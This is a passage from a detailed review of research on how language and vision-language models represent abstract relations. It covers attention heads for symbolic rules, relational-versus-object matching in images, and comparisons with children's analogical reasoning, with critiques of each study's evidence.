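The abstraction heads do what the Abstractor was built to do, although they were not designed for it. The retrieval step works only if the token "ks" already carries role A. Yang and colleagues assume that the model adds a vector for the role to the activations at that token's position, because earlier work found that language models link people to their attributes in a similar way.

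They call this symbol processing because the role is the same whatever token fills it, and the model uses the role as a pointer to look up a token stored elsewhere.

### Separating the role from the token

To find the heads, Yang and colleagues used activation patching with two kinds of contrast. The table shows both for the prompt above.

| Prompt | First example | Second example | Query | Rule | Answer |
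|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | iac, ilege, iac | ptest, yi, ptest | ks, ixe | ABA | ks |
| Role contrast | ilege, iac, iac | yi, ptest, ptest | ixe, ks | ABB | ks |
| Token contrast | iac, ilege, iac | ptest, yi, ptest | ixe, ks | ABA | ixe |

In the role contrast, both prompts end their examples with the same tokens and have the same answer, "ks", so copying activity from the role-contrast prompt into the original should not change the answer if that activity represents only tokens. If it represents roles, copying it should change A to B and make the model answer "ixe", which is wrong for both prompts. To find abstraction heads, the researchers copied activity at the last token of each example. To find symbolic induction heads, they copied it at the final "^".

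The token contrast uses two prompts with the same rule but different query tokens. Copying activity at the final "^" from one prompt to the other should change the answer only if that activity encodes the token the model is about to produce, as a retrieval head's output does.

They measured each effect with the model's logits, the numbers it gives to possible next tokens:

score = [logit(ixe) − logit(ks)] after the swap − [logit(ixe) − logit(ks)] before it

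Suppose a swap lowers "ks" from 12 to 10 and raises "ixe" from 8 to 9. The difference, "ixe" minus "ks", goes from −4 to −1, so the score is 3. The researchers kept only heads with scores so high that chance would produce even one such score in the whole model less than 5% of the time.

The effects appeared at the proposed locations. The role contrast had an effect in early layers at the last token of each example, and in middle layers at the final "^". The token contrast had its effect at the final "^" too, but in later layers. Attention patterns were consistent with the proposal, and they were sharper in the second example than in the first.

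The researchers then used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to test whether the heads' outputs group prompts by role or by token. They built sets of prompts in which the same token has different roles and different tokens have the same role.

| Output of | Correlation with grouping by role | Correlation with grouping by token |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction heads | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction heads | 0.69 | 0.03 |
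| Retrieval heads | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The abstraction heads' outputs therefore mostly encode roles, but they also contain some information about the token. A simple classifier still identified the role from these outputs with 98.6% accuracy on prompts whose tokens were all absent from its training set, and with 98.1% accuracy from the induction heads' outputs. The induction heads' outputs also fitted the role pattern better when the model answered correctly (0.63) than when it didn't (0.49).

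Yang and colleagues switched off heads in order of their scores, starting with the highest. For each kind of head, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead switched off random heads, or the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all of the model's 5,120 heads to get the same drop. This is good evidence that the model needs the high-scoring heads for the task, though they may also have other functions.

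### Thirteen models and two other kinds of analogy

The researchers then repeated the patching on 12 more models from four families. All the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models were almost perfect with ten examples and had the three kinds of head in the expected order of layers. The four GPT-2 models did poorly. They had few abstraction heads that passed the statistical test on ABA and none on ABB, but they did have heads of the other two kinds that passed their tests.

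The match between heads and accuracy fits the proposal, but the model families also differ in age and training data. Size alone is an unlikely explanation, because the largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters and the smallest Gemma-2 has about 2 billion.

Yang and colleagues also gave Llama 3.1 70B two kinds of analogy that involve more than repetition. The letter-string problems used changes such as [i j k] to [i j l], where the last letter moves one step forward in the alphabet, or [j k l] to [i k l], where the first letter moves one step back. The model solved 99.2% of the forward problems and 82.0% of the backward ones. In the verbal problems, it had to supply a synonym or an antonym, and it scored 77.0% on synonyms and 88.4% on antonyms. The same three stages appeared in both kinds of analogy.

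The attention heads that mattered for different problems only partly overlapped. The table gives the correlation between heads' scores on different problems, where 1 would mean that the same heads matter to the same degree.

| Problems compared | Abstraction heads | Induction heads | Retrieval heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA and ABB | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Forward and backward letter strings | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
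| Synonyms and antonyms | 0.19 | −0.63 | 0.46 |
| Repetition and letter strings | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Repetition and verbal analogies | 0.08 | 0.36 | −0.10 |

The verbal analogies fit the proposal least well. Induction heads that push the model towards synonyms tend to push it away from antonyms, which looks more like separate mechanisms for each relation than one operation on interchangeable roles. The letter strings also need an extra step, because the answer to [w x y] contains a "z" that is not in the query, so no head can copy it. Patching suggested that the model first retrieves the "y" and that later feed-forward layers change it to "z".

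### More examples, same heads

Llama 3.1 70B needs only two examples, so it is hard to see what each example adds. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) traced the attention heads in three smaller models as the number of examples rose from none to ten. One of these models, Gemma 2-2B, completed 17% of ABA prompts correctly after one example and 99% after ten.

As the number of examples increased, the important heads stayed mostly the same, but their effects grew. At each increase, at least four of Gemma's five strongest induction heads stayed in the top five, and the same was true of its retrieval heads. The strongest induction head's score on ABB rose from 0.9 with one example to 7.4 with ten. Qwen 3-4B's heads were less stable, and only one induction head stayed in the top five throughout.

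Wessel concludes that the mechanism is in the weights before the model sees any examples, which has to be true in some sense because weights don't change while a model reads a prompt. The more informative finding is that extra examples mostly strengthen attention heads already in use instead of bringing in new ones.

To test whether weak activity was limiting the models' performance, Wessel copied heads' activity from a prompt with ten examples into a prompt with one. The table gives percentage accuracy on ABA.

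| Activity copied | Gemma 2-2B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen 3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 59.5 | 27.0 |
| Abstraction heads | 19.5 | 82.0 | 57.0 |
| Induction heads | 70.5 | 83.0 | 82.5 |
| Induction heads, from a prompt with different tokens | 54.0 | 83.0 | 56.0 |
| Retrieval heads | 67.0 | 84.5 | 86.0 |
| All three kinds | 87.5 | 94.5 | 95.5 |
| Random other heads | 9.0 | 66.5 | 30.0 |

Gemma's accuracy rose from 17% to 88% in the main result, but the experiment's design partly explains the increase. The two prompts normally had the same answer, so the retrieval heads could have passed it on directly. Wessel replies that passing on the answer would have raised accuracy to 99%, which Gemma reaches with ten examples. That isn't a strong reply, because the swap replaced only some of the heads, and passing on the answer through only those heads could also have left accuracy at 88%.

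The fourth row is better evidence because its two prompts shared the rule but no tokens, so the copied activity couldn't contain the answer. Llama gained as much as it did when the tokens matched, while Gemma kept about two-thirds of its gain and Qwen about half. Yang and colleagues' classifier showed that the heads' outputs contain a role that doesn't depend on the tokens, and the swap shows that later parts of the model can use it.

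The swap also worked on prompts with no examples. The prompt "ks ^ ixe ^" alone doesn't indicate which rule to follow, and Gemma gave the ABA answer, "ks", 1% of the time. Swapping in the activity of seven induction heads and nine retrieval heads from an ABA prompt raised this to 56%. When the activity came from an ABB prompt, Gemma answered the same query with "ixe".

Wessel also connected the heads to function vectors. A function vector is a summary of a task that researchers extract from a model's activity on prompts with examples, then add to its activity on a prompt without examples to make it do the task. Yang and colleagues had found that the heads that produce function vectors are largely the symbolic induction heads (a correlation of 0.86). Adding such a vector raised Gemma's accuracy on ABA without examples from 1% to 86%, but only to 13% when Wessel switched off the retrieval heads.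 So the vector can largely replace the induction heads, but the model still needs the retrieval heads to turn it into a token. However, Wessel had to scale the vector to 25 times its natural size. Accuracy was 2% at the natural size, so the experiment may exaggerate the vector's effect in ordinary use.

### How such heads arise

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks from scratch on ABA and ABB prompts with one example each. Networks with the same architecture as the smallest GPT-2 developed abstraction heads, so the original model's lack of them must come from its training, not its architecture.

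The trained networks kept the query's two tokens in separate parts of the activity at the final position. Later layers rotated those parts for one rule but not the other, which put the correct token where the output layer reads it. The networks did not develop symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads, so the three steps that Yang and colleagues found are one solution among several, even for this small task.

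Li and Webb measured roles with a flip rate, the share of new prompts on which the network gave the answer required by the other rule after they added a vector to its activity. The vector was the difference between the average last-token activity over many ABA examples and the average over many ABB examples. A high flip rate means that the same vector changes the role regardless of the tokens.

The flip rate was higher when the training data were more varied. When the networks first reached 95% accuracy, the flip rate was 0% with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, 5% with 100, and close to 100% with 500 or more. With the 100-token vocabulary, training on ten rules instead of two raised the rate from 5% to 95%. Networks with small vocabularies thus first learned to complete new prompts accurately by some other method, and developed the role vector only after much more training.

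Their other method failed when the tokens changed roles. Li and Webb trained some networks on data in which half the tokens appeared only as A and the other half only as B, then swapped the halves at test. Networks with a 100-token vocabulary failed, although they had been nearly perfect on prompts like those in training. Networks with a large vocabulary still succeeded.

The network's design mattered much less. When Li and Webb removed several transformer features that seem useful for handling symbols, the flip rate stayed at 90% or more. It was 100% even in a plain feed-forward network without attention, although there they added the vector to all of the hidden activity, not just at one token. That result shows that the network has a consistent code for the rule, but not that it attaches roles to tokens.

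Small networks can also learn such patterns. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) reports that even a two-layer model trained on sequences that follow abstract templates learned a template and continued it correctly. Li and Webb found that a two-layer network with 50 tokens used the role vector from the start, while the 12-layer one first used a shortcut. They suggest that the small network lacks the capacity for the shortcut.

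Work on algebra suggests the same for relations other than repetition. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd et al., 2026) trained transformers on facts about groups, which are sets with an operation that combines two elements into a third, as adding hours does on a clock. Each token could stand for a different element in each sequence, so a network could learn its meaning only from the other facts in that sequence. The transformers had almost perfect accuracy and also handled groups absent from training.

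Todd and colleagues isolated three methods that the networks use. If the sequence already contains the answer for x combined with y, a dedicated attention head copies it as the answer for y combined with x. The networks also identify the identity element, which leaves every other element unchanged, as zero does in addition. And they keep track of which tokens belong to the same group, which limits the possible answers. Networks trained on tokens with fixed meanings had learned geometric codes for numbers instead. As in Li and Webb's experiments, the abstract method appeared when the training data made memorizing particular tokens useless.

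### Is this symbol processing?

Yang and colleagues think their results resolve the old dispute between symbolic and neural accounts of reasoning, because Llama relies on symbols that it learned rather than built-in ones. They add that the model probably carries out the three steps only approximately.

The same evidence also fits a simpler description, in which the model detects whether the last token repeats the first or the middle one, then copies the query's token from that position. Wessel calls the task "essentially a 3-column table with a copy operation". One of Yang and colleagues' own tests supports this description. They used longer rules (AABA, ABCB and ABCC) to test what determines where induction heads attend. The heads relied mainly on a token's position within its example (correlations of 0.63 and 0.73) and much less on the role of the token before it (0.33 and 0.29).

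On this description, "A" means "first position". It is still a pointer that works for any token, so it has both of the properties that Yang and colleagues require. But a variable in algebra stays the same variable wherever it appears, whereas the first token of the query has role A in all of these prompts, so they can't distinguish a variable from a position. Putting an irrelevant token in front of some lines would distinguish them, because a purely positional rule would then copy the wrong token. None of these studies reports such a test.

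The tests also use only two rules, so a network with a single internal switch between "copy the first" and "copy the second" would pass many of them. A classifier could detect the switch's position, and a swap could change it. Li and Webb trained networks on ten rules, but they measured the flip rate in those networks by swapping between just two of the rules, ABABA and ABABB.

The abstraction heads match tokens by similarity, so a head might attend to both of the first two tokens and blend their roles if they are near-synonyms or differ only by a capital letter. The prompts don't test this, because random tokens are seldom alike. The partial losses in Gemma and Qwen when the tokens changed also suggest that the roles in these models aren't entirely independent of the tokens. Yang and colleagues accept that the representations may be approximate, but point out that people's reasoning also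 depends on its content. Imperfect abstraction is therefore a poor reason to deny that a model reasons as people do.

Ordinary induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it, are a less convincing alternative explanation. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that such heads, helped by others that find the matching context, can explain how models learn repeated structures from a prompt, but it leaves open whether they can handle abstract relations. In Yang and colleagues' prompts, the query's tokens do not appear earlier. The scores of the heads they identified also barely correlate with the standard measure of ordinary induction (0.11).

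I would call the circuit symbol processing in the limited sense that Yang and colleagues define, at least for repetition in the larger models.

 

The evidence for other relations is thinner. Synonyms and antonyms rely on partly opposed heads, and none of these studies tested a model on RMTS. An abstraction head could do the first step of that task by marking the second letter of AA as a repeat of the first. But a model would also need to mark AB as having no repeat, and to compare the marks of two pairs. ABA and ABB prompts require neither, so a model could have all three kinds of head and still fail Monk and colleagues' letter-pair game.

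## Relational against object matches in vision language models

The ABA and ABB prompts test whether a model can complete a pattern, but they never include a wrong answer that looks familiar. Minegishi and colleagues turned the same patterns into pictures to test vision language models, which take images and text and reply in text. Every trial included both a relational match and a competing object match.

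### What the model sees

Each trial gives two sample images the same invented label, "a XXX", then shows Image A and Image B, and the model must choose which of them is a XXX. In one example, the first sample is a row of three blue circles (small, large, small) and the second is a row of red triangles with the same sizes. Image A, the relational match, has three green squares, again small, large and small. Image B, the object match, reuses a blue circle and red triangles from the samples but breaks the size pattern.

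Every object has one of three colours, three sizes and three shapes. All objects in a sample have the same shape, so the relation depends only on colour and size. The colours of a row follow one of five patterns (AAA, AAB, ABA, ABB or ABC), as do the sizes, so there are 25 combinations. Three colours can fill three positions in 27 ways, as can three sizes, which gives the 27 × 27 = 729 trials. Colour and size both vary in 576 trials, only one varies in 144, and neither varies in 9.

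The relational match is supposed to share no colours or sizes with the samples, but three values of each are usually too few for that. An AAB row needs two colours, and the samples have already used at least two of the three. Only the shape is always new. In the example above, the sizes in all three rows are small, large, small, so a model could match that sequence without using the more abstract rule that the third item repeats the first.

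Each model did every trial in both orders, which makes 1,458 answers. The relational rate is the share of answers that choose the relational match, and it measures preference, not accuracy. The label resembles "truffet", a made-up word that helped children choose the relational match in Christie and Gentner's study. Minegishi and colleagues ran no trials without a label, so it is unclear how much of the models' preference depends on it.

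### Scores from 21 models

The table gives the relational rate in per cent, first when the prompt forbids any explanation and then with chain of thought.

| Model | Direct answer | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.2 | 83.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.5 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 100.0 |
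| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-4 26B | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 74.3 | 97.9 |
| Gemma-4 E2B | 26.3 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 85.9 | 86.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 89.3 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 77.3 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 47.4 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 50.0 | 49.5 |
| InternVL3 38B | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| InternVL3 14B | 54.1 | 90.6 |
| InternVL3 8B | 28.9 | 51.7 |
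| InternVL3 2B | 49.5 | 46.1 |
| InternVL3 1B | 50.1 | 48.5 |

Among the commercial models, the larger ones and Gemini 3.1 Flash choose the relational match almost every time, while the small Anthropic and OpenAI models tend to choose the object match. These models date from late 2025 and early 2026. Their makers have since released stronger ones, but nobody appears to have published how often those choose the relational match.

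The commercial models' direct scores may reflect some hidden reasoning, because the prompt prevents only visible reasoning and Minegishi and colleagues report no setting that would have turned off hidden reasoning. The open models' scores don't have this problem, because the researchers read each answer straight from the logits of the tokens "A" and "B".

Claude Haiku 4.5's choices depended on which attributes varied. It chose the relation on 99.3% of trials where only size varied and 63.2% where only colour did. Its overall rate was 42.5%, so it must have chosen the relation on only about a third of the trials where both varied. Haiku can therefore detect a size pattern and prefer it to familiar objects, but apparently not when it has to follow two patterns at once. GPT-5.4-mini preferred the objects even when only one attribute varied, choosing the relation on 38.9% of size trials and 21.5%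 of colour trials.

### Why 50% and 29% mean different things

InternVL3's rate is about 50% in the two smallest versions, 28.9% at 8 billion parameters, and 54.1% and 100% in the two largest. The 8-billion version has the lowest rate but is probably ahead of the two smallest, because a rate that far below 50% requires detecting which option reuses the samples' objects. Over 1,458 answers, guessing would rarely give a rate more than three points from 50%, and always answering "A" would give exactly 50%.

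Different patterns of choices can produce the same 29% score, so the score alone doesn't show that the model prefers objects on every trial. A model would score 29% if it took the object match on 42% of trials and guessed on the rest. It would also score 29% if it recognized the relation on 29% of trials, chose the relational match on those, and chose the object match on all the others.

Qwen3.5 0.8B scores exactly 50.0% and seems biased toward answering "A". Minegishi and colleagues call the 2-billion-parameter version the smallest Qwen3.5 model without that bias.

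The two meanings also complicate their comparison with children. They liken the rise in relational matches with model size to the relational shift in childhood, and the rank correlation between size and relational rate across the 14 open models is 0.78. But the smallest Qwen and InternVL3 models have no preference, whereas children start by preferring objects. InternVL3 models prefer objects at intermediate sizes and relations only at larger ones.

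*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared vision language models, including all nine of the Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models above, with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 on six tasks. On mathematics, sentence understanding and reasoning about other people's beliefs, small models made errors like those of less able children, and larger models made errors more like those of more able children. This pattern mostly did not hold for matrix reasoning, the task closest to relational matching, in which the child picks the picture that completes a 3 × 3 grid. Even the best models struggled with that task. So a bigger model may choose relations more often, as an older child does, but this is weak evidence that a small model reasons like a young child.

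### What chain of thought adds

Chain of thought helped most where a model had preferred object matches without it. Haiku improved by 57 points, GPT-5.4-mini by 51 and Gemma-4 E2B by 57. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 first described each sample as three identical shapes in a row, then compared the options with this description to find a match.

In the list given by Minegishi and colleagues, Qwen3.5 4B and 9B score 2.4 and 4.0 points lower with chain of thought than with direct answers, although the paper says that chain-of-thought scores are higher in every family. InternVL3 8B rose from 28.9% to 51.7%, which could mean that it now finds the relation half the time or that reasoning in text led it to guess.

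The reported figures for Gemini with chain of thought also seem inconsistent. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 100.0% and Flash 99.9% in the model-by-model list, but in the breakdown by attribute, Google's models score 83.1% on trials where only colour varies and 76.4% where only size does. Those trials make up a fifth of the total, so even with perfect scores on all the others, the overall rate couldn't exceed 96%.

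Unusable replies are the most likely explanation. The list leaves out answers that the researchers' software could not read as a choice of A or B, while the breakdown may count them as misses. If so, Gemini chose the relation whenever it gave a usable answer, but it gave no usable answer on about a fifth of these trials. The list also covers only part of the trials for several Claude models with chain of thought, because some requests failed. These problems do not affect Gemini's direct scores, which are at or near 100% in both sources.

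### More objects and noisier pictures

The researchers also varied the number of objects in each image from 2 to 20. Models generally chose the relational match more often when there were more objects. InternVL3 14B went from 10% to 83% and Gemma-4 E4B from 53% to 80%. GPT-5.4-mini fell from 48% with two objects to 23% with three, then reached 67% with twenty. Each percentage comes from only 50 trials, so small rises, such as Qwen3.5 4B's from 75% to 82%, could be due to chance, but the large ones could not.

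Minegishi and colleagues suggest that the pattern becomes more noticeable as the row gets longer. Pigeons and baboons also did better with larger arrays, but much of their gain came from how mixed the array looked. A row of 20 identical objects looks very different from a mixed row of 20, so a model could be matching rows by how mixed they look, which the experiment can't rule out.

Noise had the opposite effect. The researchers made small random changes to each object's colour and size, so that two "red" objects were no longer the same shade. Under the strongest noise, Gemma-4 26B fell from about 100% to 92%, and the smaller Gemma-4 E4B fell from about 75% to 50%. InternVL3 8B, which already preferred the objects, fell from about 25% to 10%. Its shift away from 50% and towards the object match fits the idea that noise blurs the pattern while leaving the objects recognizable.

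Part of the colour effect may come from the pictures, because at the strongest setting a "green" object can look lime or yellow, and a person might also see a different colour pattern. Size noise is a cleaner test because small, medium and large objects remain easy to tell apart at every noise level. The strongest size noise also lowered the rate.

### Other ways to reach 100%

A model could score 100% without using the relation, by choosing the image with only one shape. Each sample has one shape throughout, and so does the relational match, but the object match mixes shapes from both samples. To test for this shortcut, the researchers rebuilt the object match with a single shape and gave the new trials to six models, without chain of thought. No model's rate of choosing the relational match changed by more than two points. InternVL3 38B changed most, from 100% to 98.1%.

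This is good evidence against the one-shape rule for those six models, which had all scored 89% or more. They did not include Claude Opus 4.6, Haiku or GPT-5.4-mini.

The control doesn't rule out the possibility that models choose by novelty. The relational match always has a shape that neither sample has, so a model that chose whichever image was least like the samples would also score 100%. That would be an odd way to answer "which one is a XXX?", but Minegishi and colleagues did not run the version that would settle the matter, in which both options have new objects.

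A test that uses number instead of colour and size patterns weakens the novelty explanation. The two samples have only their number of objects in common, such as three red squares and three blue triangles. The relational match is three green circles, and the object match is five red squares. A model that always chose the unfamiliar image would still score 100%, but the commercial models dropped below 100%.

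| Model | Relational rate, number task |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.0% |
| InternVL3 38B | 98.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 93.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% |
| Gemma-4 26B | 57.0% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 47.7% |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 26.6% |
| InternVL3 8B | 25.8% |

The 100% scores on the original trials therefore partly reflect how easy those trials are. They hid differences of more than 16 points between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 40 points between two open models, InternVL3 38B and Gemma-4 26B. Minegishi and colleagues accept that a test at its ceiling can't separate abstraction from simpler strategies. The number scores are also hard to interpret, because GPT-5.4 may have miscounted or may have taken "XXX" to mean red squares. Miscounting seems less likely with so few objects.

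### Object layers and relation layers

To see how the models choose, the researchers applied representational similarity analysis (RSA) to the open ones. They compared the activity at the last token of each of the four images across all six pairs. Each layer gets two scores, one for how well it groups the samples with the relational match and one for how well it groups them with the object match. Each score is the correlation between the six measured similarities and the six that the grouping predicts.

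In Qwen3.5 4B and 9B, the early layers fit the object grouping and the later ones fit the relational grouping. The relational score overtakes the object score about 45% of the way through the 4B model and 30% of the way through the 9B one. The early object stage is present even in models that answer relationally. Lepori and colleagues had found a similar order in image networks.

In Qwen3.5 0.8B, the object score stays between about 0.6 and 0.8 at every depth, and the relational score stays near −0.6. The relational score is negative partly because the two predictions correlate at −0.5, so a layer that groups perfectly by objects automatically gets −0.5 for relations. Minegishi and colleagues say these scores match the model's 50% rate, but a model that grouped images by objects and acted on that grouping would score well below 50%. The model's habit of answering "A" explains the mismatch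 better. The model has information about the objects that doesn't reach its answer.

The gap between the two scores also grew with the number of objects in the pictures in all six models tested, though only weakly in one. With noisy sizes, the average gap in the later layers of Gemma-4 E4B shrank from 0.24 to 0.15. The standard error is 0.06, so the evidence that noise had an effect is weak.

### Three heads and what they carry

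The researchers used activation patching in Gemma-4 26B to test whether these groupings affect the answer. They ran a trial twice, first with the relational match as Image A and then as Image B. They then copied the activity of one attention head, at the point where the model answers, from the second run into the first, and measured how far the model's preference moved from A towards B.

Most heads had almost no effect, but one in layer 28 of 30 pushed the answer towards the relational match, and one in layer 12 pushed it towards the object match. In Gemma-4 31B, a single head in layer 58 of 60 had an effect more than ten times as large as the strongest one in the 26B model. In five further models from three families, the strongest relational head was always in the second half of the network. Those five tests used only 30 trials each, which was enough to find a head with a large effect but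 not to rank the weaker ones reliably.

The patching results are ambiguous. The two runs differ only in which letter belongs to which image, so patching a head could change the answer either because the head carries the relation or because it carries the chosen letter, "A". A head two layers from the end of the network may well carry the letter. Yang and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in their work on ABA and ABB by using one contrast for roles and another for tokens. This experiment has no equivalent pair of contrasts to separate the relation from the letter.

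The researchers then set the strongest relational heads in Gemma-4 26B to zero and repeated 30 of the hardest trials in both orders, giving 60 answers per condition.

| Heads switched off | Direct answer | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| The strongest relational head | 86.7% | 100.0% |
| The three strongest relational heads | 50.0% | 100.0% |

Minegishi and colleagues interpret this as two competing circuits, one for objects and one for relations, the stronger of which determines the direct answer. The drop to 50% fits that account badly. If removing the relational heads had left the object circuit dominant, the model should have chosen the relational match well below 50% of the time. Instead, it lost its preference altogether, as one would expect if the three heads carry the answer to the output. The table also has no row for removing three random heads,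 so it doesn't show how much removing any three heads would lower the rate.

The chain-of-thought column is more reliable. With 60 correct answers out of 60, the true rate is very probably above 95%, so the damaged model can still find the relation by writing out its reasoning. It must do this by a route that doesn't need these three heads, but that route is still unknown.

### The same heads on ARC puzzles

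The researchers used ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles on coloured grids, to find out whether the heads matter outside the test. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The researchers tested Gemma-4 26B on 66 puzzles and Gemma-4 31B on 80, with all heads working, with the three strongest relational heads off, and with three random heads off. In both models, switching off the relational heads lowered accuracy more than switching off random ones.

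It is hard to say how much more, because Minegishi and colleagues show the drop only in a bar chart. They measure the share of grid cells that the model fills correctly, and score a grid of the wrong shape as 0. They chose this measure because Gemma-4 26B solves only about 23% of the puzzles completely, which leaves little room to see a drop. But many puzzles leave most of the grid unchanged, so a model can get many cells right by copying the input without finding the rule.

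The random heads are also a lenient comparison, because most heads hardly matter and the researchers excluded the top five of each kind from the random draw. Three heads chosen for their effect on any other task might have lowered the score just as much as the relational ones. The result therefore supports the view that the relational heads do something useful on other tasks, which counts against their being mere A-or-B switches, but it is weak evidence that they do the same thing on those tasks. The description of ARC as a naturalistic benchmark is wrong, since its puzzles are abstract grids.

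### Relations or crowded pictures?

A model may fail a visual analogy because it can't compare relations or because it can't keep track of several objects at once. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, argue for the second cause, which they call the binding problem. To see a red square beside a blue circle, a system has to tie "red" to "square" and "blue" to "circle". If it uses the same internal code for redness in every object, it may mix up these pairings and report a blue square.

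Their tests of four models fit this account. The models always spotted a lone green circle among up to 50 red ones. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, so that no single feature identified it, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell steadily as the number of objects increased. People make similar errors when they have to answer at a glance.

They also ran a relational match-to-sample (RMTS) test of 200 trials. Each pair has two relations, one for shape and one for colour, such as "same shape, different colour". The correct option shares both relations with the sample pair, and the wrong option shares only one. There is no object match, so matching individual items would help a model little. The models received either all three pairs in one image or each pair in a separate image.

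| Model | Match, one image | Match, separate images | Names every object's features, one image | Names the relations, one image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4v | 91% | 99% | 85% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 100% | 97% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Gemini Ultra 1.5 | 56% | 60% | 100% | 84% |

Showing GPT-4v less in each image removed most of its errors, as the binding account predicts. Gemini Ultra 1.5 described every object correctly in all the trials but chose the right pair only 56% of the time, and separate images raised its accuracy by 4 points, well within the margin of error. Its difficulty must lie in comparing the relations or in following the task. Campbell and colleagues attribute the models' weakness on visual analogies to crowded scenes, but that explanation doesn't fit their data for Gemini, the only model that was really weak.

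Three of these 2024 models scored above 90%, long before the 100% scores of 2026, because the options included no familiar objects. A model such as GPT-5.4-mini, which scored 32%, may therefore have no trouble with the relation itself.

Models still bind features to objects much less well than the brain does, especially when objects are crowded or share features, according to *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026). Assouel and colleagues found the position codes that Qwen2-VL uses to keep objects apart, and traced binding errors to failures in those codes. The trials of Minegishi and colleagues avoid most of this difficulty because they use four separate images with only three objects in each.

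Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*. They argue that image models and language models organize concepts in ways that no simple mapping can align, and that greater scale won't fix this. In language models, the step from "king" to "queen" resembles the step from "man" to "woman". They tested 15,455 such analogies in both kinds of model. The right answer was among the top ten guesses more than 75% of the time for every language model and less than 45% of the time for every image model.

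That may explain some failures, but it doesn't explain relational matching well. Countries and their capitals are hard to recognize in photographs, but a pattern like "small, large, small" is plainly visible. The rate of relational matches also rose with model size in all three open model families and reached 100% in two of them. A mismatch that scale can't fix should have kept the rate low.

### Analogies that children can solve

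Changes in colour and size may be the easiest relations for these models. *KiVA* (Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues, 2024) uses pictures of toys and household objects that change in colour, size, number, rotation or reflection. The subject sees one object before and after a change, says what kind of change it was, and specifies it (for example, "one object more"). The subject then sees three options, each showing a new object undergoing a different change, and chooses the one that matches the original change. This last step is relational matching with richer relations than "same" and "different". The new object is the same in all three options, so none is a better object match than the others.

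Forty-two children aged three to five, 250 adults and four models took the test. Adults were nearly perfect, and children beat chance at every step. The models were good at naming the kind of change, worse at specifying it and worst at choosing the matching change. GPT-o1, the strongest model, came near the adults only for colour in a harder version of the test, and did worse than the children on number and reflection. Each child answered only ten items, so the children's scores for any single kind of change are rough.

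Yiu and colleagues found models strongest on colour and size and weaker on number. This order agrees with the relational match rates of Minegishi and colleagues, whose main test uses relations of colour and size. GPT-5.4's rate fell to 82.5% when the relation was number. Crowded pictures are part of the reason for the difficulty. Giving GPT-o1 each change as a separate image improved its choices for colour, size and number, but not for rotation or reflection, so the binding account can't explain those two failures.

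*Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) reports results for newer models on 700 of the same items. The figures are percentages, and chance accuracy on the last step is about 33%.

| Model | Kind of change | Exact change | Matching change on a new object | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.3 | 81.9 | 87.0 | 76.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.3 | 81.0 | 39.3 | 30.7 |
| GPT-4o | 96.7 | 65.1 | 54.9 | 35.1 |

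Claude Sonnet 4.5 stated the exact change four times out of five but did little better than chance when it had to find that change in a new object. A hint about which kind of pattern to look for raised its accuracy on this last step from 39.3% to 57.0%. The items have been public since 2024, so the models may have trained on them, which would inflate these scores.

### Working out the change and applying it

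Sonnet 4.5's failure on the last step suggests that applying a relation is the hard part. Li, Chickering and colleagues (2026), in *VisAnalog*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They edited photographs in one to four steps, such as a rotation, a flip, a colour shift or a swap of two quarters of the picture. The model sees photograph A, its edited version B and another photograph C, then answers a multiple-choice question about what C would look like after the same edits. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the 617 questions, where chance is 25%.

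| Edits | People | GPT-o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-VL 72B | InternVL3.5 38B | InternVL3.5, told the exact edits | InternVL3.5, shown the edited photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 77.4 | 71.2 | 51.8 | 51.3 | 70.8 | 80.5 |
| 2 | 90.0 | 66.0 | 49.7 | 39.6 | 32.1 | 70.4 | 79.2 |
| 3 | 90.0 | 49.0 | 48.4 | 43.3 | 21.7 | 62.4 | 77.7 |
| 4 | 90.0 | 30.7 | 29.3 | 52.0 | 26.7 | 53.3 | 80.0 |

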